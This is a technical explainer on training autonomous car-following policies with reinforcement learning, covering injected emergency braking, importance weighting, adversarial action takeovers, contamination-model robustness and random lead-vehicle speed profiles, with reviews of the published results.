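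A pulse requires a much smaller gap than a full stop. Suppose the ego vehicle copies the lead vehicle's speed one second late, and the lead vehicle accelerates back at 5 m/s² as soon as it stops braking. A one-second brake then shrinks the gap by at most 3.75 m, and each further second of braking shrinks it by another 5 m. If the lead vehicle stops and stays stopped, the gap shrinks by 25 m. A policy trained only on isolated one-second pulses can therefore keep a 4 m gap and never crash in training. If the lead vehicle braked to a full stop, the ego vehicle would hit it 1.3 seconds after the braking began.

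Raising the injection probability is a poor substitute for making each braking event last longer, because it rarely produces sustained braking. Even at a probability of 50 per cent, the vehicle brakes in all of five consecutive rounds only 3 per cent of the time.

Persistence also affects what a policy can infer from the first second of braking. With independent draws, a lead vehicle that has just braked is no more likely than before to brake at the next draw, so the policy gains little by reacting early. If braking usually persists, the lead vehicle will probably keep slowing, and the policy benefits from braking at the first sign.

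A designer can choose something in between by giving the brake a probability q of ending in each round. It then lasts 1/q rounds on average. In the long run, as many brakes begin as end. If b is the share of rounds in which the lead vehicle is braking, or standing still after a brake, this means (1 − b)·p = b·q, and so

b = p/(p + q).

Independent draws are the special case q = 1 − p.

| Onset p | Release q | Average length of a brake | Brakes that last at least five rounds | Share of rounds braking |
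|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 (independent draws) | 1.2 rounds | 0.05% | 15% |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 5 rounds | 41% | 43% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 20 rounds | 81% | 75% |
| 0.15 | 0 | never ends | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 20 rounds | 81% | 17% |

The top and bottom rows spend a similar share of time braking, but most braking events in the bottom row end in a full stop, while almost none in the top row do. With rare, long braking events, the policy therefore learns about full stops while still training mostly on ordinary traffic.

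### What permanent braking crowds out

If the lead vehicle never releases the brake, each episode turns into a permanent emergency. At an injection probability of 15 per cent, the lead vehicle drives normally for an average of 5.7 rounds out of 40. It then brakes for about five rounds and, if no crash ends the episode, stands still for the remaining 29. Ordinary driving makes up 14 per cent of the training data, and waiting behind a stopped vehicle makes up 73 per cent.

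Some ordinary skills take longer than 5.7 rounds to practise. Closing a gap of 100 m at a relative speed of 5 m/s takes 20 rounds, and the chance of 20 rounds without an emergency is 4 per cent. A policy that never learned to close such gaps would look over-cautious in ordinary traffic, though the cause would be lack of practice.

Permanent braking also makes the learner discount future driving rewards more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward for ordinary driving k rounds ahead is normally weighted by 0.9ᵏ. If each round has a 15 per cent chance of ending ordinary driving for good, the average weight falls to (0.9 × 0.85)ᵏ, as if the discount factor were 0.765. Manoeuvres that reduce reward now but increase it in later driving become less attractive.

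Lowering the injection probability removes few emergencies, because a permanent brake can begin only once per episode. At a probability of 5 per cent, 87 per cent of episodes still contain a permanent brake, and ordinary driving rises to 17 rounds per episode. Ending the episode a few rounds after the cars have stopped would also remove most of the waiting.

### When a short gap pays

How does the probability affect the gap that the policy chooses? Suppose there are only two gaps. The short one earns 0.1 more per round than the long one, but costs 10 if the lead vehicle brakes in that round. The long one is safe. On average, the advantage of the short gap is

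0.1 − 10p per round,

so it pays only while p is below 0.01. At 15 per cent it loses 1.4 per round, and the learner chooses the long gap.

Now suppose that in real traffic the lead vehicle brakes hard with probability p₀, one round in 10,000. At that rate the short gap is ahead by 0.099. Training at p instead of p₀ has the same effect in this model as keeping the real rate and multiplying the crash penalty by p/p₀, because

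10·p = (10·p/p₀)·p₀.

Here, injecting braking events at 15 per cent in effect multiplies the penalty by 1,500, from 10 to 15,000, which the designer may not have intended.

The equivalence depends on details of the model. If the short gap earns its extra 0.1 only in rounds without a brake, the multiplier is the odds p/(1 − p) divided by the odds p₀/(1 − p₀), or about 1,760. The equivalence is even less exact when the brakes are long, because braking also replaces ordinary driving.

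Even when injection and a larger penalty lead to the same choice, injection is much less noisy. Crashes contribute roughly the crash probability times the square of the penalty to the variance. That is 22,500 for a penalty of 15,000 at the real rate and 15 for a penalty of 10 at the injected rate, so with injection the learner needs about 1/1,500 as many samples for the same precision. Injection is also more selective. A larger penalty applies to every crash, including one in which the ego vehicle runs into a slower car that never braked, whereas injected braking increases the weight only of crashes that follow hard braking, and the policy may become no more careful about anything else.

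A designer can also apply such a multiplier to data the learner already has. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2025), the learner sorts its stored experience into types such as collision, braking and normal driving, and calculates how often to replay each type. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes a policy trained on recorded driving, with rare braking and launching manoeuvres weighted more heavily in the training loss. Replaying critical moments more often seems to help, since it led to far fewer simulated collisions than uniform sampling in the experiments in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025). But these methods can only repeat events already in the data, so they cannot show the learner a car braking hard in front of the ego vehicle if none ever did.

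### Where caution levels off

If we add a third gap, longer than the safe distance, it earns less reward than the safe distance and prevents no further crashes. The safe distance is therefore still the best choice at any probability above 1 per cent, whether the designer injects braking at 2 per cent or 90 per cent. The policy does not become more cautious as p rises further because it can already avoid the harm completely, and the reward it gives up to do so does not depend on p. If the emergencies vary in severity, the best gap may increase with p, but only up to the largest gap that any of them requires.

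An experiment on a simulated walking robot is consistent with this. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, modified a standard task called Ant so that moving faster than a speed of 2 carried a 5 per cent chance of damage, which ended the episode with a large penalty. They then trained policies with the chance of damage fixed at 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent. All of these policies performed about equally well at the true rate of 5 per cent. A robot that stays below the speed threshold avoids the damage altogether, so raising the probability further has little effect on what it learns. They tried no fixed rates between 5 and 30 per cent, so we don't know at what rate this levelling off begins.

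Caution keeps growing if a more careful policy crashes less often but can never rule out a crash. Suppose each extra metre of gap costs 0.004 per round, and the chance that an emergency ends in a crash falls with the gap g as e^(−g/20). The average cost per round is then

0.004·g + 10p·e^(−g/20),

and it is lowest at g = 20·ln(125p). The best gap is 4.5 m at a probability of 1 per cent, 59 m at 15 per cent and 83 m at 50 per cent. Each doubling of the probability adds 14 m, and there is no safe distance at which the increase would stop.

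Some emergencies end in a crash whatever the policy does. If every policy suffers the same loss, these emergencies add noise but give no reason to prefer a larger gap. If only moving cars are at risk, however, the policy can avoid the loss by not driving. When driving earns a reward of 1 per round and such a crash carries a penalty of 10, standing still becomes the better choice once the crash probability exceeds 10 per cent. Starting most episodes in recoverable states, as Prebet and colleagues did, keeps these emergencies rare.

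### Weighting the samples back to the true rate

*Importance weighting* keeps the extra emergency data that injection provides, but undoes the change in the objective. The simulator produces emergencies with probability p, and the learner multiplies each sample by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. A braking round gets the weight p₀/p, which cancels the multiplier p/p₀, and every other round gets (1 − p₀)/(1 − p). With an injected rate of 15 per cent and a true rate of one in 10,000, the weights are 0.00067 and 1.176. The short gap's average advantage is then

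0.15 × 0.00067 × (0.1 − 10) + 0.85 × 1.176 × 0.1 ≈ 0.099,

the same as in real traffic.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, used these weights to estimate how much reward a fixed policy collects when rare events can strike regardless of what it does. They built on temporal-difference learning, which keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s, the discounted reward that the policy can expect from there on. After each step, the learner moves this estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′. Frank and colleagues multiply that target by the weight w:

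V(s) ← V(s) + α·[w·(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)],

where α is the learning rate.

Their algorithm also chooses the injection probability. It starts the probability at one half and keeps running estimates of how much of a state's value comes from rare events and how much from normal steps. It then sets the probability to the rare events' share of the total, within limits that ensure both kinds of step still occur. The algorithm therefore samples harmful events often, even if they are very rare.

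Frank and colleagues first tested the algorithm on small random environments with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which had a true probability of 0.1 per cent per step. Standard temporal-difference learning had larger errors even when it was given 2,300 steps for every step of the algorithm, enough for a 90 per cent chance of at least one rare event. In a second test, the policy built and maintained a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, where each link failed about once in 1,460 days. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days, and its estimate settled quickly. The standard estimate fluctuated widely, although it reached the same value in longer runs.

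Both tests only evaluated a given policy, and the results for learning a better one are mixed. In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank (2009) extended the method to policy learning and found that it did not outperform the standard approach on network planning. Frank also warns that too many rare events leave too few normal samples for the estimate, which is the crowding-out problem again.

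Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, report better results with a similar extension. Their learner decides which server should run a mobile user's service and whether to keep a backup copy elsewhere, when servers fail 1 per cent of the time. After training with weighted, more frequent failures, it placed backups and had a lower average cost at the true failure rate than a learner that had trained at that rate. In the larger of their two main tests, its cost during normal operation was higher because it had to store and move the backups, but its average cost was still lower. The comparison somewhat favours the method, however. Siew and colleagues note that the competing learners in the smaller test learned only a uniform or random policy, so better-trained competitors might have closed part of the gap.

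Weighting can also make learning very noisy when episodes are long, because a method that learns from whole episodes multiplies together the weights of all their rounds. In the example, an episode of 40 rounds without braking has a weight of about 660, and a single braking round reduces it by a factor of about 1,760. Episodes without braking make up 99.6 per cent of real driving but only 0.15 per cent of the simulated episodes, so one or two out of 1,000 simulated episodes would carry nearly all the weight.

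This problem is familiar from testing controllers for rare failures, where weighting is attractive because plain simulation is so slow. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) calculates that plain simulation needs ten billion runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 1 per cent. The paper notes that capping the weight at each state does not limit the product over a sequence, so it uses a smoothing parameter to narrow the range of the weights instead. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lets the sampling probabilities depend on the current state, because earlier adaptive methods scaled poorly to long sequences.

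The basic update used by Frank and colleagues avoids most of this noise because it applies the weight of only one step at a time. They warn that the product of weights across steps is needed again when the learner approximates values from features of the state, as it must in any large problem. They could omit the product only by assuming that normal and rare states share no features. This assumption would be hard to satisfy in car-following, where a braking lead vehicle looks much like a slow one.

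Another reason for caution is that the correction restores the true objective, including its tolerance for rare crashes. In the two-gap example, the weighted learner chooses the short gap because it earns more at the real rate and a penalty of 10. A designer who wants the long gap must either leave the samples unweighted or raise the penalty above 1,000. With weighting, the larger penalty causes little noise, since a crash with a penalty of 1,000 enters the average as only 0.67. The designer can then use the injection probability to control how much emergency data the learner gets, and the penalty to control how cautious it becomes.

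### Fixed, per-episode and changing probabilities

The simulator can decide once per episode whether an emergency will occur and then pick a round for it at random, instead of drawing in every round. If the lead vehicle brakes permanently in half the episodes, it drives normally for an average of 30 rounds out of 40, compared with 5.7 when the simulator draws at 15 per cent in every round. However, the agent encounters half as many emergencies.

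Drawing once per episode also makes the importance weights much less extreme. If the true rate is one emergency braking event in 10,000 rounds, 0.4 per cent of real 40-round episodes contain one. If the simulator puts one in half the episodes, the weights are about 0.008 for an episode with an emergency and 2 for one without. The advantage of drawing in every round is that the probability of an emergency stays constant, so the policy cannot learn to expect one at a particular time. No experiment seems to compare the two methods directly.

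*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) shows that a single draw per episode can work well. The method learns the policy and the event probability together, choosing the probability that makes the weighted gradient least noisy. In one task, mountain car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ciosek and Whiteson shifted the landscape and multiplied the penalties by 1,000 in 1 per cent of episodes. An ordinary learner made almost no progress on the average penalty, because nearly all its data came from normal episodes. OFFER raised the event probability to about 80 per cent when the policy could see which landscape it was in, and to about 90 per cent when it could not.

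Their learner was slower at first on normal episodes. When the policy used the same features for both landscapes, the learner soon caught up because what it learned from the rare event also helped in normal episodes. Paul and colleagues caution that the method's weights can become unstable if the event affects anything beyond the start of an episode, as an emergency brake mid-drive would.

Paul and colleagues leave out the weights, so the training samples are biased, and they adjust the event probability as training proceeds. In each iteration, their algorithm picks a probability, collects a batch of episodes and updates the policy. It then runs the new policy with and without the event and averages the results by their real probabilities to measure performance at the true rate. It fits a statistical model to these measurements to predict which event probability is likely to produce the best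 next policy at that rate.

They compared this with other ways of choosing the probability, using Ant and Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. In Half Cheetah, the robot should normally run at a speed of 2, but in 2 per cent of cases the target speed is 4 and reaching it earns a large bonus. The scores below are median returns over ten training runs, measured at the true rates.

| Event probability in training | Ant | Half Cheetah |
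|---|---|---|
| True rate | −1,669 | 1,071 |
| Every case simulated, gradients weighted by true rates | 273 | 2,796 |
| New random value in each iteration | 576 | 2,133 |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 674 | 5,464 |

Training with events at their true rate failed on both tasks. On Ant, a random event probability without weights did better than exact weighting, so restoring the true objective does not guarantee faster or better learning. The algorithm's choice of event probability mattered far more on Half Cheetah than on Ant, probably because the policy cannot observe which target applies and no single speed suits both targets, so each probability leads to a different compromise.

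The evidence for changing the probability during training is weaker than it may appear from the table. On Ant, the algorithm kept the probability near 50 per cent throughout, and policies trained at fixed probabilities eventually caught up. Those policies learned much more slowly at first, which Paul and colleagues take as evidence that the probability should respond to the current policy. On Half Cheetah, the algorithm raised the probability only from about 50 to about 60 per cent, once the robot could reliably run faster than 2. Training with a fixed probability also avoids the extra simulated episodes that the algorithm needs to measure each new policy.

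*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that unconstrained adversarial traffic can deprive a driving policy of useful gradients and make it drive too conservatively. It proposes adjusting the difficulty of the scenarios to match what the policy can currently learn.

If a designer changes the probability by hand, the final value matters most. In the two-gap example, a learner that trains long enough at the final probability learns whichever gap is best at that probability. If the schedule starts at 15 per cent and settles at 0.1 per cent, the learner first learns the long gap and eventually abandons it. It keeps the long gap under any schedule that settles above 1 per cent.

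## Training against an adversary that acts with fixed probability

Prebet and colleagues injected scripted emergencies in which a car braked hard and never stopped braking. A more general approach replaces the script with an *adversary*, which acts with a fixed probability in each round and chooses the action that is worst for the policy.

Having the adversary act with a fixed probability is a compromise between worst-case and ordinary training. Robust optimisation usually prepares a policy for the worst case regardless of its likelihood. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) warns that this can reduce performance nearly all the time to guard against something that almost never happens. If the adversary acts in only one round out of ten, the policy trains mostly in ordinary conditions. The result also depends on what the adversary is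 allowed to do, because too much freedom makes the policy short-sighted instead of careful.

### An adversary at the controls

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary take over the agent's own controls. In each round the policy picks an action, but with probability α the simulator carries out the adversary's action instead. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return against the most harmful adversary. The value V of a state s under this policy satisfies

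V(s) = (1 − α)·max_a [r(s,a) + γ·E V(s′)] + α·min_b [r(s,b) + γ·E V(s′)],

where a is the policy's action, b is the adversary's, and E V(s′) is the average value of the next state after that action.

The maximum and the minimum are separate, so in each round the policy picks the action that would be best if the adversary did not act in that round. The policy is still cautious because V is low for states in which one bad action would do great harm, so it avoids entering them.

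In this model, the adversary disturbs only the agent's own actions. In car-following, it could press the ego vehicle's accelerator but could not make the lead vehicle brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the adversary accelerates the ego vehicle at 5 m/s² for one second. If the policy then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 5 m before the speeds match again. If the adversary acts in n consecutive one-second rounds, the gap shrinks by 5n² metres, or 20 m for two rounds and 45 m for three. At α = 0.1, the chance that it acts in all three of any given three rounds is one in 1,000.

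This would teach the policy to brake when the ego vehicle closes in on a slower car. The closing speed is 5 m/s whether the ego vehicle is at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s or at 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, and it has to brake in both cases. But it would never meet a lead vehicle that keeps slowing down, so the policy would have no incentive to keep the 25 m gap that a full stop requires.

Tessler and colleagues also studied a variant in which the adversary interferes in every round and the simulator carries out the blend (1 − α)a + αb. They compare takeovers to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as extra weight on a robot.

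### Results on simulated robots

For small problems, Tessler and colleagues alternate between computing the best policy against the current adversary and shifting the adversary towards its most harmful response to that policy. They prove that this converges to the solution for an adversary that takes over with fixed probability.

For larger problems, they train three neural networks, and the proof no longer applies. The networks are the policy, the adversary, and a critic that estimates the return following each action, assuming that the adversary will continue to take over with probability α. The algorithm modifies DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions such as motor torques. In the version they chose for takeovers, they update the policy ten times for each update of the adversary.

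They tuned the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. They tried α at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with five training runs per setting, and tested each final policy over 100 episodes. The tests had no adversary, but the robot's mass differed from its mass in training. Takeovers worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while blending showed no clear pattern.

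This range includes the 15 per cent that Prebet and colleagues used on the highway, but it is weak support for their choice. A control round in the standard Hopper simulation lasts 8 milliseconds, so α = 0.1 means about a dozen takeovers per second, nearly all lasting one or two rounds, which is closer to a tremor than to an emergency stop.

Tessler and colleagues then used α = 0.1 on other simulated robots. They tested the policies by replacing some actions with random ones and by changing the robots' masses. In most tasks, both variants outperformed ordinary DDPG under disturbance. Both also did better without any disturbance, which surprised the researchers.

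The exception they discuss is InvertedPendulum, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and the policy trained with takeovers did worse than the ordinary one. They suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that a strong adversary prevents the agent from ever learning to balance the pole. The second explanation resembles starting a driving episode in a state where a crash is unavoidable, because in both cases the learner sees few successful recoveries.

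Part of the improvement without disturbance probably came from exploration. Learning algorithms usually add random noise to the agent's actions so that it tries different ones. On Hopper, the takeovers worked better than the baseline even without this noise.

In another experiment, they switched the adversary off while collecting data but left it in the critic's calculations, so the learner estimated the harm from takeovers without experiencing any. For takeovers, performance improved only when the learner had both the calculation and the experience. This suggests that a learner may need to experience emergencies during training, although the experiment did not involve driving.

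### A worst case that can be any state

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, give the adversary far more power. With probability R, the adversary picks the next state from all the states in the problem. Otherwise, the next state follows from the current state and action as usual. They adapted this *contamination model* from robust statistics.

The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, V_min. Wang and Zou write the problem in terms of costs, but in terms of rewards the robust Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state under the best policy, is

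V(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γ(1 − R)·E V(s′) + γR·V_min].

Their algorithm, robust Q-learning, needs no disturbed samples. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a), the return to expect after action a in state s. After each ordinary step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ(1 − R)·V(s′) + γR·V_min,

where V(s′) is the highest estimate in the next state and V_min is the lowest such value across the whole table. Wang and Zou prove that the table converges to the correct values, and that it needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary Q-learning.

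### Why the policy becomes short-sighted

The term γR·V_min is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum:

V(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γ(1 − R)·E V(s′)] + γR·V_min.

Now subtract a constant from every value and define

W(s) = V(s) − γR·V_min/(1 − γ(1 − R)).

Substituting this into the equation cancels the worst-case term and leaves

W(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γ(1 − R)·E W(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation of the undisturbed problem with the discount factor γ(1 − R) instead of γ. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which action is best, so preparing for a jump to the worst possible state gives the same best policy as ignoring the jump and discounting future rewards more heavily.

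A learner with discount factor γ has an *effective horizon* of 1/(1 − γ), the total weight it gives to present and future rounds. For γ = 0.99, this is 100 rounds. With R = 0.15, the discount factor falls to 0.8415 and the effective horizon to about 6 rounds.

This can make the policy take more risks. Suppose a crash puts the car in a permanent state with a penalty of 1 per round. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 100 for a crash now and 95 for a crash five rounds from now. At 0.8415, those penalties fall to 6.3 and 2.7, while a reward of 0.1 for driving faster in the current round is still worth 0.1. There is less to gain from avoiding a crash because the adversary has made disaster likely whatever the policy does.

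The derivation also makes Wang and Zou's experiments harder to interpret. They trained an ordinary and a robust Q-learner on two small tasks, Frozen Lake and Cart-Pole, in a simulator that sometimes moved the agent to a random state. They then tested both without these jumps. The robust learner earned more reward, and its lead grew with the probability of a jump and with R.

However, a jump to a uniformly random state also adds the same amount for every action. If jumps occur with probability p, the ordinary learner should eventually find the best policy for a discount factor of γ(1 − p), and the robust learner should find the best policy for γ(1 − p)(1 − R), which is even further from γ. By this reasoning, the robust learner has no obvious advantage. Its lead may come from faster learning or from how episodes end, which the derivation ignores.

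Wang and Zou also tested against jumps to the worst state in a third task, Taxi. Robust Q-learning received more reward than a method in which the adversary also had to be trained, and its results varied less. The trained adversary had to learn which state was worst, while robust Q-learning could read it from its table.

### Limiting the event to what a car can do

A braking lead vehicle cannot send the ego vehicle to an arbitrary state. It takes only a few metres out of the gap in the first second, and what happens next depends on how large the gap was. If such a brake begins with probability p per round, the equation becomes

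V(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γ(1 − p)·E V(s′) + γp·B(s,a)],

where B(s,a) is the value of the situation at the end of a round in which the ego vehicle takes action a while the lead vehicle starts to brake. At 25 m/s with equal brakes, holding speed at a gap of 30 m leaves enough room to stop, but at 20 m it leads to a crash. B therefore differs between actions and gaps, so it has to stay inside the maximum.

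In the earlier example with two gaps, the learner stopped choosing the short gap once p exceeded 1 per cent, because only the short gap led to crashes. If the adversary can cause a crash at any gap, crashes lower the average reward of both gaps by the same amount. The short gap keeps its advantage of 0.1 per round whether R is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so the learner has no reason to choose the longer gap.

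A policy can learn about distance even if the limits are unrealistic. If it trained behind lead vehicles that stop instantly, it would learn to keep a gap, though a larger one than real braking makes necessary. It would learn nothing about distance only if the harm were the same at every gap.

A designer can cause this problem by accident. Suppose the simulator sometimes places a stationary obstacle 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle, regardless of where the lead vehicle is. Whether the ego vehicle can stop then depends on its speed, not on the gap it has kept. Training on this event would teach the policy to drive slowly, but the policy might still follow other cars too closely.

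Takeovers of the agent's actions fall between the two extremes. Tessler and colleagues show that their model is equivalent to one in which, with probability α, an adversary determines the next state, limited to what some action could cause from the current state. The harm therefore depends on the current state, so the policy can reduce it by avoiding states where one wrong action is dangerous.

### Later work on the contamination model

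Later papers confirm the reduced discount factor but interpret it differently. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the equivalence and takes it as a sign that the contamination model has limited uses. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) treats it as an advantage. The paper assumes a failure state with a value of zero, the lowest possible, so the worst-case term disappears and standard methods can solve the problem. It concludes that a shorter effective horizon makes a policy more robust, but recommends keeping the original discount factor when setting safety limits and testing the policy.

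Which view is right depends on the hazard. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the model for systems that suffer random perturbations, adversarial attacks or outliers in the data. Giving less weight to rewards that may never arrive makes sense if a fault can occur at any moment, whatever the controller does. A braking car is different because the ego vehicle can prepare by keeping its distance.

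The contamination model remains in use because it is easy to compute with. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it along with robust Q-learning, on the grounds that designers rarely know the exact range of possible disturbances.

A common alternative is to limit the *total variation*, which is how much probability the adversary may move between next states. Wang and Zou note that a total-variation limit of R allows every disturbance that their model allows, and possibly more. Extra options can only help the adversary, so the total-variation model is at least as conservative as theirs, although they conclude that it is less so. If the undisturbed next state is certain, the two models are identical. Switching to total variation in a simulator with predictable drivers would therefore not teach the policy about distance either.

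### Later tests of action-robust training

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) extends the takeover model to episodes of fixed length, in which an adversary takes over with at most a given probability. Experimental evidence since then has been less favourable.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods on four simulated robots. Each cell below gives the average return without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest attack they tried.

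| Task | Ordinary training | Random noise added to actions | Takeovers or blending, whichever scored higher | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

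On all four robots, training against an adversary reduced the return when there was no attack, by 9 per cent on Hopper and by more than 80 per cent on Ant and HalfCheetah. It improved the return under the strongest attack only on Walker2d and Hopper, where training with simple random noise did almost as well.

These results contradict the earlier finding that action-robust training helps even without disturbance. One possible reason is that Nie and colleagues used TD3, an improved version of DDPG, as their baseline. TD3 may benefit less from the exploration that an adversary provides.

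The comparison has weaknesses too. Nie and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their attacks made small changes to every action instead of taking over completely in a few rounds. They also report only the better of the scores for takeovers and blending, so we cannot tell how takeovers scored on their own.

Their own method keeps two estimates of the return, one for ordinary conditions and one for the worst small change to each action. It trains the policy on a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary estimate. The objective therefore explicitly includes performance in ordinary conditions, which may help explain why the method did not sacrifice it.

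Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), who present the *RRLS* benchmark tasks for robust reinforcement learning, describe a more general risk of training a policy and an adversary together. When both improve by small gradient steps, they can stop changing at a point that does not solve the worst-case problem. The policy may then be cautious about the attacks it met in training but still vulnerable to others. Some later methods train against a population of adversaries to reduce this risk.

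Zouitine and colleagues also report that methods which learn only from the undisturbed simulator generally perform worse than methods which can sample the disturbances. This agrees with the experiment in which takeovers helped only if they actually happened during training. The finding also suggests that robust Q-learning, though convenient, loses some performance because its learner never has to recover from the events it is preparing for.

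## Random speed profiles for the lead vehicle

A lead vehicle can become dangerous in training without a script or an adversary if its speed varies randomly over a wide enough range. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2024) trained a policy this way in *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning*. They report that policies trained on recorded driving can crash in safety-critical situations, while theirs had no accidents even when the lead vehicle braked at full force.

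*Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (Hart, Okhrin and Treiber, 2021) had already described the method in detail. This preprint's settings may differ from those of the final 2024 article. For example, the preprint lets the ego vehicle brake at up to 9 m/s², while *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2024 article's limit as 5 m/s².

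### The process and its parameters

In the preprint, the lead vehicle's speed v follows an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, a random walk that is constantly pulled back towards an average. In each round of length Δt, the simulator updates the speed by

v ← v + θ(μ − v)Δt + σ√Δt·z,

where z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The average speed μ is 7.5 m/s, the strength of the pull θ is 0.132 per second, the noise level σ is 3.847 (in m/s per square root of a second), and a round lasts 0.1 seconds. After calculating the speeds for a whole episode, Hart and colleagues clip them to between 0 and 16.6 m/s. If the calculated speed stays negative for a few seconds, the lead vehicle stands still for that time.

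The *correlation time*, 1/θ, is how long a deviation from the average speed typically lasts. Here it is 7.6 seconds, after which 37 per cent of a deviation remains on average. The long-run variance, σ²/(2θ), measures how far the speed strays from its average. The corresponding standard deviation is 7.5 m/s, as large as the average speed, so the lead vehicle stands still about 16 per cent of the time.

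Kumar and colleagues use almost the same values and derive them from a desired speed V of 15 m/s and a comfortable acceleration a of 2 m/s². They set μ = V/2, θ = a/V and σ = √(Va/2). The standard deviation is then V/2, and the correlation time is V/a, the time a car needs to reach its desired speed from rest at the comfortable acceleration.

### Correlation time as a form of persistence

The longer the correlation time, the longer a lead vehicle that slows down stays slow, and the more the gap shrinks. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at the average speed when the lead vehicle suddenly slows by 5 m/s. If the ego vehicle holds its speed and we ignore the clipping, the gap shrinks on average by 5 m/s multiplied by the correlation time.

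The correlation time also affects how often the lead vehicle stops abruptly. The table keeps the variance at the preprint's value.

| Correlation time | Chance that a lead vehicle at 15 m/s is standing still 3 seconds later | Average gap lost after a sudden slowdown of 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15% | 5 m |
| 7.6 s | 1.2% | 38 m |
| 60 s | practically none | 300 m |

Increasing the correlation time therefore makes slowdowns last longer but also makes abrupt stops rarer. Raising the variance restores some of the abrupt stops, but it also makes the lead vehicle spend more time at standstill or at top speed. With a scripted brake, the designer can choose the onset and release probabilities separately.

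The random process also differs from a scripted brake in that braking doesn't persist. The lead vehicle's speed carries over from one round to the next, but a hard brake in one round doesn't make another more likely in the next, as with independent draws. Even if braking did persist, the policy in the preprint couldn't have used it as a direct warning, because it observes its own speed and acceleration, the lead vehicle's speed and the gap, but not the lead vehicle's acceleration.

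### How often hard braking arises

Hart and colleagues do not report how often the lead vehicle brakes hard, but the parameters determine it. The table gives the chances for a lead vehicle travelling at 15 m/s.

| Average deceleration | Over the next 0.1 s | Over the next second | All the way to a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 m/s² | 37% | 13% | 1.2% (within 3 s) |
| At least 9 m/s² | 26% | 1.3% | 0.1% (within 1.7 s) |

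The lead vehicle brakes hard frequently, but only for an instant each time. Its speed typically changes by about 1.2 m/s in a 0.1 s time step. This is an acceleration of 12 m/s², which exceeds the 9 m/s² that the preprint treats as the physical limit of braking. Hart and colleagues chose the parameters to reflect how real drivers move. The resulting motion is plausible over several seconds, but no real car could reproduce the speed changes from one time step to the next.

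Full stops are much rarer. In the long run, only about one round in 1,300 has the lead vehicle travelling at 15 m/s or more but stationary three seconds later. An episode has 500 rounds, and neighbouring rounds often belong to the same stop, so most episodes contain no such stop. The policy reached its best average reward after about 8,900 episodes, so training had probably still included several hundred such stops by then. Some would have been harmless, because every episode starts with a gap of 120 m and the ego vehicle needs time to close it.

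### The reward

The reward in each round has three parts:

reward = r_safe + 0.5·r_gap − 0.004·(jerk/2)².

The safety term r_safe depends on how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision if the lead vehicle kept its current speed. It is zero when the required deceleration is at most 2 m/s² and falls towards −1 as the deceleration rises above that. The preprint calculates this deceleration as the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is twice the value from elementary mechanics. If Hart and colleagues trained with the formula as printed, the penalty begins earlier than they intended. The reward has no separate penalty for a crash.

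The gap term r_gap peaks at a gap of 2 m plus the distance covered in a time T, normally 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s this is 24.5 m. The reward falls steeply at shorter gaps and slowly at longer ones, because Hart and colleagues wanted the ego vehicle to approach gently instead of rushing to the ideal gap. They report in the 2024 article that conventional reward designs can encourage aggressive approaches to other vehicles.

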